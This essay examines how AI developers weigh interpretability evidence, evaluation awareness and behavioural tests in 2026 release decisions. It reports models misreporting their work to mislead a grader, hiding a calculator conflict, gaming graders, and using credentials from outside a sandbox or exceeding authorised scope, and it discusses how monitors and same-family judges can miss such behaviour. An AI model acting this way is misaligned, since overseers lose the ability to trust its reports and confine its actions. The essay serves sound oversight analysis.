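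In early 2026, internal evidence helped diagnose particular faults in Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect faulty training data. They could check this independently by looking at the data, where they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

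In another case, which involved possible deception, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the network gave the same result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The conclusion that it registered the discrepancy is well supported. The absence of earlier references to deception is weak evidence that it had no plan to deceive, because the tool that produces the descriptions can miss awareness even right beside an explicit statement of it.

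Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. In the model's audit, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader and characterized the line as a way to mislead it, which the model's written output did not reveal. Checking the script would have shown that the line was false, so the internal evidence mattered mainly for the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the case as a finding of the audit, not as a reason to withhold the model.

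### From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.2

The system card for Opus 4.8 gives figures for the gap between the model's written reasoning and its internal activity. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. When Anthropic translated activations into text, it found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, and signs of exploiting that awareness in about 0.5%. The 0.1% is best compared with the 0.5%, because awareness of a grader can be harmless, but the comparison is loose because the 0.5% also includes cases that Anthropic considered benign. Anthropic accepted that reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to monitor for grader awareness, but still rated the alignment risk very low.

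Mythos 5 followed in June 2026. Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. This evidence came mainly from the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on 24 July, compared it with Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic had rated Fable 5 a very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

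The rating changed soon afterwards, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The reason was greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, three weeks later, kept the rating at low.

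By then Anthropic also had a regular measure of evaluation awareness. An investigator with access to internal tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made. cheema quotes the results from the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

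| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% | No new concern compared with Fable 5 (very low) |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | Low |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Low |

The rating worsened between the first two models, although the measure hardly changed, and stayed the same when the measure rose by seven points. Internal evidence about evaluation awareness therefore does not seem to have determined the rating.

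The 43% figure is also hard to interpret. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose the audit had found misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, and awareness had prevented it in every transcript that scored 6 or more. If those transcripts would otherwise have shown misbehaviour as often as the rest, the rate without awareness would be 2% ÷ 0.57, or about 3.5%, which is a modest correction. The correction would be larger if the model mostly recognised the tests that would otherwise have led it to misbehave, but readers can't tell from the published percentage which case applies.

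According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model voiced suspicion of being in an evaluation more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, so it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testers and research on the model's internal workings.

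Some of the clearest evidence about Mythos 5.2 came from its behaviour. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Such a large fall probably reflects a change in behaviour under test, but it is weaker evidence of an equal improvement in actual use, because Mythos 5.2 also recognises tests more often.

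Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how the rating combines these kinds of evidence. The argument has eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have escaped the alignment assessment. Others concern the models' ability to act covertly and the safeguards that would limit the harm if they did. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

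For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated this argument. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, thezvi explains that the model's greater capabilities weakened three of the eight claims, including the one that depends on the alignment assessment. Anthropic kept the overall rating because it considered the conclusions to have more support than they needed. thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that reporting only the changes since the last model makes it easy to dismiss each one as too small to matter.

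### What decided OpenAI's releases

OpenAI's decisions in the same period also depended on behaviour. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra even though it said that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers have people or other models read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If the reasoning becomes less informative, good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, and evidence from activations becomes more valuable.

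Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer can see a model exceed its authority without looking at its activations. Even if a model recognises that it is being tested, that does little to excuse such a result, because overstepping during a test gives no reason to expect more restraint in use.

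In late 2026 Anthropic announced a delay, though reports disagree about what it delayed. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* says the company postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. Omni's *Anthropic senarelägger släpp* describes a six-week wait before public release and a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses its latest AI to develop a more powerful version. HuffPost Greece reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision precautionary and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. According to Omni, the shorter wait gives researchers time to study the model, so evidence from inside the model could influence what happens next even though it did not cause the delay.

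In these cases, bad behaviour was enough to stop a release or worsen a rating, while internal evidence mostly helped explain behaviour or qualify good results. This division is reasonable while the internal methods are unproven. It becomes risky if models behave well in nearly every test, because bad behaviour would then rarely appear before release.

### Who checks the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI both profit from the models they assess. Bank supervisors would ask whether a model's reviewers have the incentives, competence and influence to challenge it, although current American guidance for banks leaves out generative AI. When a company publishes a system card, outsiders can at least find gaps, as cheema did.

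Outside testing is a stronger safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, as did Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The Institute had earlier found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. This is an independent sign that models are getting better at recognising evaluations. But outside testers often have little time, and thezvi suspects that METR based its conclusions about Mythos 5.2's research abilities on few tests.

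Neither kind of scrutiny works well unless someone states in advance what result would change the verdict. thezvi raises this problem about the biological and cyber assessments, and it applies equally to evaluation awareness. Without a pass mark, a score of 43% cannot count as a failure. Anthropic could commit to a limit beforehand, for example that suppressing evaluation awareness must not raise the rate of deception by more than one percentage point. Any such number would be partly arbitrary, but it would prevent the developer from choosing the standard after seeing the result.

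### Judges from the same family

Language models related to the one under review do much of the checking. For Opus 4.8, its predecessor Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's principles, while a variant of Opus 4.7 conducted some of the audits. Natural language autoencoders are even more closely related to the model they describe, since both of their parts begin as copies of it.

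Related models may miss the same problems. If two judges each miss 20% of bad transcripts and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if they miss the same transcripts, the second judge catches nothing new. Anthropic checked whether the judge for Opus 4.8 gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, and concluded that such favouritism had little effect. This check does not rule out errors caused by similar training, which would occur even without a label.

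Developers have practical reasons to use their own models. These models can read far more transcripts than people can, and they already run on the company's secure systems. People can check a sample, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the 186 descriptions. To find shared blind spots, the sample has to include transcripts the judges passed as well as those they flagged. Judges from other developers would also help, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

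### How well the internal methods are validated

The results for Opus 4.8 show why validation matters. Signs of exploitation appeared in 0.5% of episodes, but the numbers alone are not enough to establish what those signs mean. They may be real, in which case much of the behaviour is missing from the model's written reasoning. They may be real but mostly harmless. Or they may be false alarms, in which case the tool meant to make up for the limits of written reasoning is unreliable.

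Suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 moderately increased deception, important omissions and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggested that awareness might make the model slightly more honest and thorough, in which case it behaves somewhat better in tests than in use. But Anthropic also suppressed meaningless directions for comparison, and one of them reduced the model's statements about testing roughly as much as the evaluation-awareness directions did. Some of the effect may therefore have come simply from disturbing the network.

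Anthropic also found it reassuring that Opus 4.8 was poor at following instructions about what to include in its written reasoning, since a model that cannot control this text should find it hard to hide plans deliberately. This argument does not cover reasoning that never reaches the text, which the activations seemed to show.

The best reply is that Anthropic does not have to rely on any one method. In the Russian-language case, the training data confirmed the hypothesis. In the calculator case, two internal methods agreed about how the model reached 491. The auditing benchmark had a known answer. These are good reasons to use internal methods to find problems, but weaker reasons to treat the absence of a signal as evidence of safety, because nobody has shown how often the methods miss a dangerous representation in a model as large as those under review. In Pando, too, several tools that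 described what a model represented did not show what its decisions depended on.

### From a model to the system around it

Even a correct verdict on a model may not hold for the product that contains it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as:

B = f(M, S, C)

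M is the model, S is the software around it, including instructions, memory and tools, and C is the context, including users and the people who oversee the model. Testing M alone cannot determine B unless S and C are fixed or do not affect B.

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system may withhold a recommendation that the first would give, even though both use the same model parameters.

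A review of ten benchmarks for language models and one for automated judges found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its uncertainty or citing a source. Only one covered the user's control over how the model reaches an answer, and only partially. Two outside coders applied the scoring rules independently and agreed on 92% of their scores, so the results depend little on one person's judgement. They still depend on the rules, which gave no credit for partial coverage in borderline cases.

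A further experiment used 180 transcripts from three leading models, each run with four sets of surrounding instructions. Instructions designed to help users check answers raised one model's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. Each of the 12 combinations had only 15 transcripts on average, so the experiment could have missed small effects. Still, the large difference between the two models shows that a safeguard tested with one model may not work with another.

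Vishwarupe and colleagues do not claim that testing models is useless, and some verdicts carry over better than others. If a model lacks the knowledge to design a weapon, different instructions will not supply it, though a search tool might. Several claims in Anthropic's August report concern monitoring, sandboxes and other safeguards during internal use, rather than the model itself. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable blocks many cybersecurity and biology requests that Mythos allows, so the same internal evidence has to support two different release decisions.

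Internal methods face this objection too, because activations depend on everything in the model's input. An evaluation-awareness score from an audit describes the model as it ran with the audit's prompts and tools. If a hospital adds patient records and its own instructions, the activations change, and the cues that distinguish a test from real use may change too. To find out whether the score still holds, the developer or the hospital would have to repeat the measurements on the complete system, ideally with samples of its real traffic.
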